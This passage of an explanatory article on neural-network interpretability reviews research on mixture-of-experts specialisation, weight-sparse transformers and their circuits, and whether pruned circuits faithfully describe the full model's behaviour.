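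The circuits have fewer connections partly because the whole sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer. The reduction in heads is better evidence that the circuits are simpler, because training did not directly penalise the number of heads. Both results measure circuit size, and the researchers did not test whether people understood the smaller circuits better.

One example suggests that sparse attention makes a model's computation easier to trace. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues traced how features related to "large" raised the score of "small". In the sparse GPT-2, five heads carried 80 per cent of the effect, all by moving information from the position of "large" to the last token. In the original model, it took more than forty heads to account for the same share. Tracing all the effects for one prompt also took minutes instead of hours, because closed gates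 have no effect to compute.

The objection about mixed vectors still applies, since a head that attends to "large" receives everything the earlier layers have added to that token's vector. But if every layer is sparse, someone can trace the few open gates back to the earlier tokens that could have contributed. This wasn't possible in the classifiers with LSTM encoders.

Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour. The MLPs stay dense, and a circuit that preserves 90 per cent of a preference leaves the rest unexplained. The circuits also differ from those of the original models. In GPT-2, only 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same before and after the extra training, so a sparse circuit is at best a partial guide to how the original model did the task.

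### Dividing the work among experts

A mixture of experts makes the MLP layer sparse in whole blocks. The router multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix to get one score per expert, selects the few highest, and combines their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router did not select. Developers adopted this design because it lets a model have many more parameters without using them all on every token.

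A mixture of experts could also reduce superposition, because features interfere only if the same expert handles them. If 20 features share one hidden vector, 190 pairs can interfere. If a router divides them evenly between two experts and uses one at a time, only 90 pairs can.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) added experts to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. It compared a dense network that had 20 dimensions for 100 features with networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. The dense network always had a lower loss, which fits the idea that superposition improves performance, but the gap shrank as the number of experts grew.

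These results are limited evidence about individual neurons, because Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if it doesn't overlap with others, even if its direction runs across several neurons. Overlap also remained common. In 100 networks with ten experts each and ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no monosemantic features.

### Cleaner neurons in real models

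Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared the neurons of dense models and mixtures of experts, using 12 language models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect the concept from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model has not spread the concept over many neurons.

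Single neurons in experts often detected a concept almost perfectly, while those in dense models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, so total size doesn't explain the difference. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, had neurons that were less clear than those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent of its experts. These models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of routing.

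The method favours the experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues reported the score from the best layer for each concept and, in mixtures, the best expert, so mixtures had many more chances to produce a high score. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If 90 per cent of those tokens were examples of the concept, a probe that labelled every token as an example would have an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set. Rebalancing the examples after routing would remove the second advantage.

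A neuron that detects one concept well may also respond to others that the test doesn't include. The results are therefore good evidence that some expert neurons are unusually clean, but not that most have only one meaning. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

### Does a whole expert have one role?

Herbst and colleagues also explained each expert as a whole. In a test similar to AutoInterp, a language model described each expert from the 20 passages where that expert contributed most, and most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another responded to the administrative geography of Iran.

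To check the descriptions, they wrote new prompts in which a given expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to that word. It was inactive on 80 per cent of prompts written for other experts, but this figure means little because OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts on each token. Random routing would leave a given expert inactive 87.5 per cent of the time.

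The same arithmetic limits how specialised an expert can be. If the router uses the experts about equally, as training usually encourages, each one in OLMoE handles about one token in eight. Brackets in LaTeX are far rarer than that, so an expert described as handling them must also process much other text. A description based on the expert's 20 strongest passages can miss that other text, as with SoLU neurons.

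Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the sequence of experts a token passes through is more informative than the individual experts, which they consider polysemantic mostly on the basis of earlier research. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that shared a path through nine layers often had related meanings, even in different languages.

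Such groups are bound to be narrow. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers, far more than the 10 million or so tokens the researchers used. A better test compared the part of each vector that affects the router with the part that doesn't. Grouping tokens by either part gave interpretable groups at least 95 per cent of the time. But samples of ten tokens from groups based on the part that affects the router contained 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for groups based on the other part. The router therefore seems to respond more to a token's function than to its exact form.

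Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. The router only multiplies a vector by a matrix, so it must give similar vectors similar scores, and it may also give similar scores to quite different vectors. Specialisation therefore reflects how the model arranges its vectors, which researchers do not understand well even in dense models. When different models answered the same maths question, the experts they used overlapped by about 60 per cent, no more than for entirely different questions. In deeper layers, unrelated texts sometimes activated almost identical sets of experts.

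Korznikov and colleagues also say that the active units in mixtures of experts remain polysemantic, citing *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025). That study introduced a training objective that encourages experts to specialise, and models trained with it achieved the best result in over 85 per cent of 33 comparisons on standard tests. This suggests that ordinary training leaves room for more specialisation, but test scores don't measure how many meanings a neuron has.

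Using many more experts would let each one handle a smaller share of the text. Chaudhari and colleagues describe two architectures built for interpretability. Monet has about as many experts as a vocabulary has entries, and MoE-X combines wide ReLU experts with routing that favours sparse activations. If a model used 8 of 50,000 experts on each token, an average expert would handle one token in 6,250, which is rare enough that it could have a fairly specific role.

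*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives an example from a model with 8,192 experts. The word "bank" activated mostly different experts in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", with an overlap of 14 per cent in the first two routing steps and 33 per cent in the third. This shows that the router distinguishes the two senses, but not that each selected expert has only one role.

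## What do transformers trained with mostly zero weights look like inside?

In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few experts, but every neuron in those experts can still take input from all the residual channels. Applying TopK to activations leaves the connections just as dense. Explaining why a neuron fired may therefore require considering thousands of weights, most of which contribute a little. Training can remove most of these connections by penalizing weights or by limiting how many can be nonzero.

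### Charging for long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, added a cost for weights to the training of small networks. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, gives every neuron a position in space, with each layer in its own row, and minimises

prediction loss + λ × (sum of d|w| over all connections),

where w is a weight, d is the distance between the two neurons it connects and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all the distances were equal, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that brains are modular partly because long nerve fibres take up energy, space and time, while an ordinary artificial network has no reason to keep related neurons together.

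In one set-up, each row is 2 units wide and the layers are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.5 between two neurons in line with each other adds 0.05 to the penalty, and the same weight between opposite ends of the rows adds 1.05. Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections that would be shorter if two neurons changed places. So every 200 steps, the method looks for pairs of neurons in the same layer that would lower the penalty if swapped, and swaps them along with all their weights, which doesn't change what the network computes.

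The structure of a problem can be easy to see in the resulting networks. When one output depended only on the second and fourth inputs and another only on the first and third, the network split into two parts with no shared inputs. A network that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 formed three modules. Removing any one module reduced its accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but a vote among three would normally give the same result without one voter, so each module probably supplies part of the answer.

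The penalty reduced performance modestly. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. The loss on one formula rose about elevenfold, but only to 0.0013.

Liu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to work out the slope of a line from one example and apply it to a new point. Few neurons remained active, but pairs of them encoded the slope together in a nonlinear way, and no single neuron represented it. Even a very sparse network can therefore spread one quantity over several units. The researchers did not try the method on language models and said it was unclear whether it would work on larger problems.

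### Why fix the number of weights?

An L1 penalty makes many weights small but not necessarily zero. Liu and colleagues drew every weight as a line whose thickness matched its size, and their diagrams look sparse because the thinnest lines are invisible. Removing those connections means choosing a cut-off and setting every weight below it to zero, which may make the network perform worse.

In a transformer, rescaling can lower a penalty on weights without changing the predictions, just as it can lower a penalty on activations. Halving every weight and bias that writes to the residual stream, including the token embeddings, halves the stream, but the next normalisation layer restores its size.

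Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead fixed the number of nonzero weights, so they could widen a model while keeping that number exactly constant. This is difficult with a penalty because its strength controls the number of zeros only indirectly. They published their results in November 2025 and presented them at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

They also tested penalizing a smooth approximation to the L0 norm, which gradient descent can lower directly. When this penalty was strong, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning. The researchers limited the penalty to prevent this, but on a small language-modelling task the method still had slightly higher loss than TopK at every level of sparsity.

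### Training with a budget of connections

Gao and colleagues started with a transformer similar to GPT-2, usually with 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels. Each training step begins with an update from AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that uses a weight's recent gradients to decide how far to move it. The procedure then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, and the limit also applies to biases and token embeddings.

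Suppose a matrix has four entries and the procedure keeps the two largest in magnitude. If AdamW changes (0.50, −0.20, 0, 0) to (0.51, −0.18, 0.19, 0.01), the procedure keeps 0.51 and 0.19 and sets the other two to zero. A removed connection can return because AdamW still computes updates for weights that are zero. But a removed weight starts each step at zero, so it returns only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight the procedure would otherwise keep.

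Training starts with a dense model. The fraction of weights that can be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models, and then stays constant. If it falls to 1 in 1,000 over the first half of training, about half the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models needed a higher learning rate, so they raised the rate as the number of nonzero weights fell. They also kept at least four nonzero weights in most neurons, to reduce the risk that some would stop working.

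Several changes to the architecture support the sparse weights:

- A version of TopK keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. It applies to the neurons, to the queries, keys and values, and to what each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream.
- RMSNorm replaces LayerNorm. It divides a vector by its overall size without subtracting the mean, so zeros stay zero. LayerNorm would turn the zeros in (0, 0, 3, 1) into negative numbers.
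- A bigram table adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. The table is dense but easy to interpret, and it saves the sparse weights from having to memorise which tokens often follow each other.
- Each attention head has only 16 channels. The researchers had the impression that smaller heads were more often monosemantic, but did not measure this systematically.

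The training data was Python code generated by two OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens were especially simple, repetitive code, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues hoped that simple code would make circuits easier to see in small models, but they did not test how much it helped. The models took far more compute to train than dense models of similar ability, because zeros scattered through a matrix do little to speed up computation on current hardware.

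### From a model to a circuit

A model with a million nonzero weights is still too large to read in full. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to decide whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable's name, which depends on whether the variable is a set or a string.

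Their pruning method gives each node a number, which acts as a switch. A positive number leaves the node on, and a negative one fixes it at its average activation over the pretraining data. The model's own weights stay the same while gradient descent adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes left on),

where c sets the cost of each node. A switch that is either on or off has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. After this training, it searches for the number of nodes at which the task loss is 0.15. Guessing between two tokens gives a loss of 0.69. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 86 per cent has a loss of 0.15.

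Gao and colleagues call their circuits global because the same switches apply to every prompt in a task and every position in the text. Each of Korznikov's circuits, which have about 12 neurons, accounts for only a single prediction.

When researchers compared a sparse and a dense model with equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges. The gap was similar at every target loss they tried. They averaged circuit sizes with the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large circuits. For circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505.

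Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted. An edge is any nonzero weight between two nodes in the circuit, so if ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if only a few matter. The sparse model can have the same number of nodes and far fewer edges, so the 16-fold figure does not mean that it uses a sixteenth as many units or concepts. The figure is still relevant to readability, because someone has to explain each edge or show that it is unimportant.

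The figure also depends on how well pruning works, since it may miss the smallest circuit that exists. If pruning works worse on dense models, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of sparsity. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning the pruning separately for each model and task, with 256 runs each time. Their method also found much smaller circuits than a simpler approach that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the task.

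They then did the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task fell sharply. This test is needed because a circuit can be sufficient for a task without being what the model relies on. If a model had two independent copies of a mechanism, pruning might keep either one, but deleting that copy would do little harm. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the model needs these nodes for the task. They are weaker evidence that the nodes work the same way inside the full model, and Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), which replicates the main results, argues that they may not.

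### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day studying each in detail. The simplest circuit, which closes strings, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's less technical account of the research, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), says it uses five residual channels, two MLP neurons, one channel for queries and keys, and one for values.

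Suppose the model has read `print("hello world` and must predict the next token. The vocabulary has separate tokens for a bracket followed by a double quotation mark, `("`, and a bracket followed by a single one, `('`. Two residual channels distinguish these tokens. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects double quotation marks and another detects single ones.

The two neurons write to two other channels. Channel 985 is positive after either kind of opening quotation mark, so it records that a string has begun. Channel 460 is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type. The circuit's next step is in layer 10 (counting from 0), where one attention head computes its keys from channel 985 and its values from channel 460.

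At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. The token with the largest key, which is the opening quotation mark, therefore gets the highest score. With round numbers in place of the real activations, and a score of 4 for the opening quotation mark, the head works like this:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type | Attention score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
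| `("` | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.95 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| `world` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Multiplying each quote type by its attention weight and adding the products gives 0.95. The head writes this sum to channel 83, which makes `")` more likely as the next token. If the string had begun with `('`, the sum would be −0.95, and `')` would become more likely.

The circuit also works for longer strings. With 40 other tokens instead of three, the opening quotation mark would get an attention weight of only 0.58, but the result would still have the right sign because the other tokens contribute nothing to the quote type.

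The diagram by Gao and colleagues shows every node and edge in the circuit but simplifies the query, which varies slightly in the real model. When they fixed the query at a constant value across all their pretraining data, the loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. Most of the query's effect therefore comes from its constant part.

The researchers also checked whether the nodes have the same meaning outside the task. Across the pretraining data, the value this head writes to channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They say they picked this example because it was unusually clear, and that only some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning across all the data.

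### Counting brackets

Another task is to decide whether a Python list should end with `]` or `]]`. The answer is `]]` when one list is nested inside another, as in `[[5, 3`.

The token `[` writes to three residual channels. A head in layer 2 combines them into one value, which is high at every opening bracket and low elsewhere. This head's queries are close to zero, so every token gets about the same attention weight, and the head averages its values over the text so far. It writes the average to channel 1249, where a higher number means a more deeply nested list.

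A head in layer 4 makes `]]` more likely when the number in channel 1249 is large enough. This number sets the head's query, which raises or lowers the tokens' attention scores. The tokens compete for attention weight with an attention sink, which has a learned constant score, and they outweigh it when the number is large enough. If the sink has a score of 20, a token with a score of 15 gets less than 1 per cent of the weight between the two, and a token with a score of 25 gets more than 99 per cent.

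This procedure has obvious flaws, because it measures the share of tokens that are opening brackets instead of counting them. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]`, wrong |

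Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of error. When they put a comment that ended in an opening bracket before a flat list, the model predicted `]]`. When they made a nested list very long, the full, unpruned model predicted `]`. Its mistakes closely tracked the fall in channel 1249's value.

These predictions support the explanation more strongly than the pruning results do. Pruning selected the circuit for its performance on the task, whereas the researchers used the mechanism to predict how the model would fail on inputs the circuit had not been selected to handle. They probably could not have predicted both errors from a vague or mistaken account of the circuit.

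Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may average over brackets too, but they could have failed for another reason, such as having seen few long nested lists in training, so the failure alone does not show that they use the same mechanism. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model more directly by training a sparse model alongside a dense one and translating between their activations.

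The simplified bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges. To simplify it, the researchers removed a layer-3 head that largely repeated what the layer-2 head did and scaled up the layer-2 output to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, because two parts that look redundant on one task may have different roles elsewhere. To check for this, they replaced the layer-3 contribution with a multiple of the layer-2 one across the pretraining data. This raised the loss by 0.0007, while setting the contribution to zero raised it by 0.004, so the layer-3 contribution is mostly, but not entirely, redundant.

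### Reading the weights without a task

Pruning requires someone to choose a behaviour first, which seriously limits its use for discovering behaviours no one had thought of. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse models will eventually make this choice unnecessary. A person could start with a node whose meaning is clear and follow its connections to the next node, without any examples of a particular task.

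How practical this is depends on how many connections lead away from the circuit. The two neurons and two attention channels in the string-closing circuit have 41 edges in total, of which the circuit uses 9. The other 32 might support other behaviours or have little effect, but one person could examine them all. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without the task.

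They are less hopeful about the others. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The simplified circuit leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which add 1,217 more edges. Someone who did not already know about the bracket task would have about 1,500 edges to consider and no obvious way to tell which ones belonged together.

The third circuit, which keeps track of a variable's type, falls between the two. When the code contains `current = set()`, a head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the position of `set()`. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses that name to locate the position of `set()` and copies the type from there. The circuit uses seven attention channels, which have 100 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues believe this account is right but partial, and they think the circuit may be difficult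 to understand without the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests the idea on a larger scale by trying to explain single weights without choosing a task. The method sets a weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 rules, as short Python functions, that might describe those places, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

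A rule has to pass two tests. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring the weight only where the rule holds must undo at least 0.0003 of that increase, and restoring it only where the rule does not hold must undo at most 0.0001. The rule also cannot apply to more than half of all tokens. These conditions catch descriptions that are too broad or leave out much of what the weight does, which AutoInterp can miss. The researchers then tested the best rule for each weight on ten new samples of text.

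| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

The two short-story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Only about 2 per cent of the sparse model's weights are nonzero. For every 1,000 possible weights, it therefore has about 20 nonzero ones, of which about 2 have a rule and 18 do not. The dense model has 1,000, of which 15 have a rule and 985 do not. Sparsity helps a reader mostly by leaving far fewer weights to explain.

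The percentages are low partly because the method's rules are short functions of nearby tokens, which cannot easily express that a phrase refers to a person or that a bracket is still open. Weights with larger effects were easier to explain, and about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models had a reliable rule. The choice of language model changed the rates by as much as 30 percentage points on a less strict version of the test, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

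A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. In the Python model, one neuron seemed simply to detect numbers, but the rules for its nine nonzero input weights covered different cases, including numbers with one, two and three digits. Some of these weights had effects too small to measure reliably, but the example suggests that reading the weights can reveal parts of a concept that describing the neuron's activations would miss.

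### How sparse weights affect activations

Weight sparsity also makes activations sparser without an explicit limit on them. Values in the residual stream are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured kurtosis instead and found that it was higher in models with sparser weights. Higher kurtosis means that more of the variation comes from rare large values, which suggests that the channels became more selective but does not show that each one has a single meaning.

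The reverse effect is less certain, since *Self-Ablating Transformers* found no sign that sparser activations lead to sparser weights. These results favour starting with the weights if the goal is to make both sparse.

When Gao and colleagues also made activations sparse, a mild limit on the share of active units improved the trade-off between circuit size and pretraining loss, but a strict limit worsened it. This may be why they settled on 1 in 4 active units, far more than the 1 in 1,000 neurons active in Korznikov's Sparse Transformer. They also found that a model with sparse weights could have more active units before its features became polysemantic, possibly because a neuron with only a few inputs computes little, so the model needs more neurons at once to make a prediction.

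Sparser weights do not improve every aspect of readability. A node is easier to explain if it is simply on or off, because its exact strength needs no explanation. The researchers restricted each node in a circuit to two values and measured how much the task loss rose. Many circuits still worked, and larger models generally did better when the number of nonzero weights was held constant. But at a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights usually did better, even though sparser models had smaller circuits. Some nodes can be understood even though they need more than two values. For example, the bracket circuit has to distinguish text outside a list, inside one list and inside a nested list.

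Some nodes also remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for more complex tasks. Concepts could still be spread over several nodes that also had other roles, though much less than in dense models. The researchers found randomly chosen nodes "somewhat interpretable". They note that small models are unlikely to represent very complex concepts anyway, so these results may be weak evidence about larger ones.

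Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations for why some nodes are still polysemantic. A small amount of superposition among a few nodes might be useful to a model however many nodes it has, and then sparse weights would never remove it completely. Alternatively, their models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of hidden units while large sparse autoencoders have millions of features. If width is the problem, much wider models with the same number of nonzero weights should have fewer polysemantic nodes.

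## Do the small circuits describe what the model really does?

When pruning produces a small circuit with a low task loss, that part of the model can do the task, but the full model may do it in another way. If so, the circuit is a poor guide to how the model will behave on new text, or to which weights someone should change.

Searching through many possible circuits can turn up one that does a task the model never learned. Suppose a network has 20 units with random weights, and the task is to answer "he" or "she" for each of ten names. Each unit can be on or off, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible masks. If each mask answers at random, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten names right, so about 1,000 masks will do the task perfectly even though the network has learned nothing about names. A real model has thousands of units, and gradient descent searches its masks far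 more efficiently than trial and error.

Jacob Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, published on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, cites earlier studies in which random networks performed well on vision tasks once a suitable mask was chosen, without any training of the weights themselves. This is more surprising than the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a random network contains small subnetworks that can match the full network after training.

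### A replication on short stories

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on SimpleStories, a collection of short stories. One was dense and had 128 residual channels. The others had 1,024 to 4,096 channels, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. Drori then pruned the models on three tasks:

- After a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach", predict "he" or "she".
- Complete a sentence such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name.
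- Decide whether a short sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Gao and colleagues' main result, which they found on code, therefore mostly held up in natural language.

Gao and colleagues measured circuits by their number of edges, which favours sparse models, while Drori counted nodes. Drori's replication is therefore some evidence that sparse models can do these tasks with fewer nodes as well as fewer edges. However, the sparse models were much wider, so some of their advantage could come from the search having more masks to choose from.

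The circuits also looked easy to interpret. In one circuit for choosing "him" or "her", an attention head read mostly from the start of the prompt, where the first name was. It wrote a value to one channel, positive if that name was female and negative if it was male, and a positive value made "him" less likely. But this account came from activations in the pruned model, and Drori found that pruned models often worked differently from the originals.

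### What changed after pruning

Drori first gave the pruning method a nonsensical task. The target word was "is" after a male name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is", and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 per cent for the target word.

The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size reflects something about what the model has learned. But a 30-node circuit with a low loss is weak evidence that the model performs a task. The nonsense circuit probably used the model's real ability to distinguish male names from female ones, and pruning connected it to the wrong words. Researchers could use scrambled tasks like this as a baseline and measure how much smaller the real task's circuit is.

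Another circuit, for predicting "he" or "she", left out the full model's attention pattern, in which the relevant head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no nodes for queries or keys, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. With seven tokens, a value of 1 at the name and 0 elsewhere gives an average of 0.14, which is enough to identify the gender if later steps amplify it. Someone who read only this circuit would conclude that the model does not locate the name.

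Some nodes also took on new roles. One responded negatively to female names in the pruned model but positively to male names in the original. Another detected questions after pruning, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Pruning can cause such changes because it removes some of a node's inputs. For example, suppose a node receives +1 from a detector of question words and −1 from another node that responds to the same words. The two inputs cancel, but if pruning removes the negative one, the node becomes a question detector.

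The clearest failure appeared when Drori changed the prompts slightly. The pruning examples for "him" and "her" always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", both rules give "him". If Alex, who is male in these stories, replaces Mia, the correct answer is still "him", but the rule based on the second name gives "her".

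The full model with 3,072 channels was right 89 per cent of the time when the names had opposite genders and 81 per cent when they had the same gender. It must therefore have relied mainly on the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times, changing only the random starting masks and the order of the data. In the 77 runs that reached a task loss below 0.15, pruning often found only the rule based on the second name, and the resulting circuit was almost always wrong on same-gender prompts. Other runs found circuits that handled these prompts correctly, so the explanation a researcher got depended partly on the random seed.

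*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines this problem formally. It defines a circuit as ε-faithful if its accuracy on a task is at most ε below the full model's, and a model as showing circuit non-uniqueness if two different circuits meet that standard. It measures the circuits' overlap as the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across the two. Two 30-edge circuits that share 10 edges, for example, have an overlap of 10/50, or 0.2. Both pronoun rules could be faithful on the original prompts by this definition, so it can't be used to identify which mechanism the model uses.

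### How normalisation helps a small circuit

The average of 0.14 in the attention example would normally be a weak signal. But pruning also removes most of what other nodes write to the residual stream, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number, which makes the signal larger. LayerNorm restored weak signals in SoLU models in a similar way.

Suppose a few nodes together add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer. If the stream's size is 5 in the full model, normalisation turns their contribution into 0.1. If pruning reduces the stream's size to 0.5, the same contribution becomes 1. The circuit then gives a confident answer that these nodes could not have produced by themselves in the full model.

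To remove this advantage, Drori recorded the numbers by which the full model's normalisation steps divided its activations, then used the same numbers in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss. They did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the model with 1,024. Luck in tuning may explain this, because Drori used a single set of pruning settings for all 100 runs on a given model and task. Freezing normalisation therefore didn't reliably make circuits faithful.

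Gao and colleagues found that pruned models were often badly calibrated, so they also fitted a scale and a shift to the final scores. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. A larger scale can turn a circuit's uncertain predictions into confident ones without changing its nodes, so low task loss after this adjustment is weaker evidence that the circuit reproduces the model's confidence.

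### Does this undermine the original circuits?

Drori blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is promising. A sparse model could have simple mechanisms that pruning fails to find, or more complicated ones than the small circuits suggest.

The tests also differed from the original procedure in how they treated removed nodes. Drori fixed them at zero (zero ablation), because this usually gave much smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average activation (mean ablation). Drori later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, but it would have required about 100 nodes for the simple task of predicting "he" or "she". One commenter on the post reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits than zero ablation. A circuit's size depends heavily on what researchers do with the nodes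 outside it.

Drori therefore did not show that the original circuits are wrong. The bracket-counting circuit has better support than most, because its mechanism correctly predicted two errors that the model makes. The pronoun circuits based on the second name fail this kind of test. Most of the 20 circuits in the original study have had no comparable check, yet the comparison between sparse and dense models depends on the sizes of all of them.

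### A stricter standard

Gao and colleagues had warned that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They compared it with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. In causal scrubbing, if two activations of a node have the same meaning under an explanation, swapping them must not affect performance. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its activation with any value the node takes on ordinary text must not affect performance either.

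Mean ablation replaces a node's activation with a single value, its average. Suppose a node is +1 on half of all tokens and −1 on the other half. Its average is 0, a value it never takes. Causal scrubbing would replace its activation with +1 or −1, and the circuit would have to work with either. This can reveal that a supposedly irrelevant node would disrupt the circuit when it takes its normal values.

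By this standard, the circuits were not fully faithful. One way to meet the requirement about interchangeable values is to treat each node as either on or off. The researchers could do this without much loss on some tasks but not on others. In early experiments, the requirement about irrelevant nodes, even on its own, was much harder to meet than the mean ablation test.

They defended mean ablation by arguing that unusual combinations of activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation would tend to make circuits look worse than they are. The argument is reasonable for a set of nodes chosen in advance, but pruning chooses the set by its effect on task loss. Even if only one set in a million artificially improved performance, a good search might find it. Drori's nonsense circuit shows that this can happen with zero ablation, though mean ablation may be less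 vulnerable.

The researchers also relied on their reverse test, which removed only the circuit. This did damage, so the nodes probably matter, but the full model can need a node for a different reason from the one the pruned circuit suggests. The question detector that appeared after pruning could be an example.

An easier test can instead miss part of a mechanism. In activation patching, researchers replace a node's activation with its activation on a paired prompt. For the task of tracking a variable's type, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. The part of the circuit that copies the name has the same activations in both prompts, so patching misses it. Gao and colleagues found that this method made good scores easier to achieve but gave unsatisfying circuits.

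Drori suspects that causal scrubbing may be too strict and tried a simpler measure. Drori found the nodes whose removal did the most damage and checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens and had no clear meaning. They may only have kept other activations in their usual range, as a constant would, so Drori wasn't convinced that a faithful explanation had to include them.

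### Removing nodes in every combination

In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher in parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts, proposes instead to test removing nodes in different combinations. Removing many nodes at once can hide their importance because their effects may cancel out, and varying the combinations makes it harder for this to go unnoticed.

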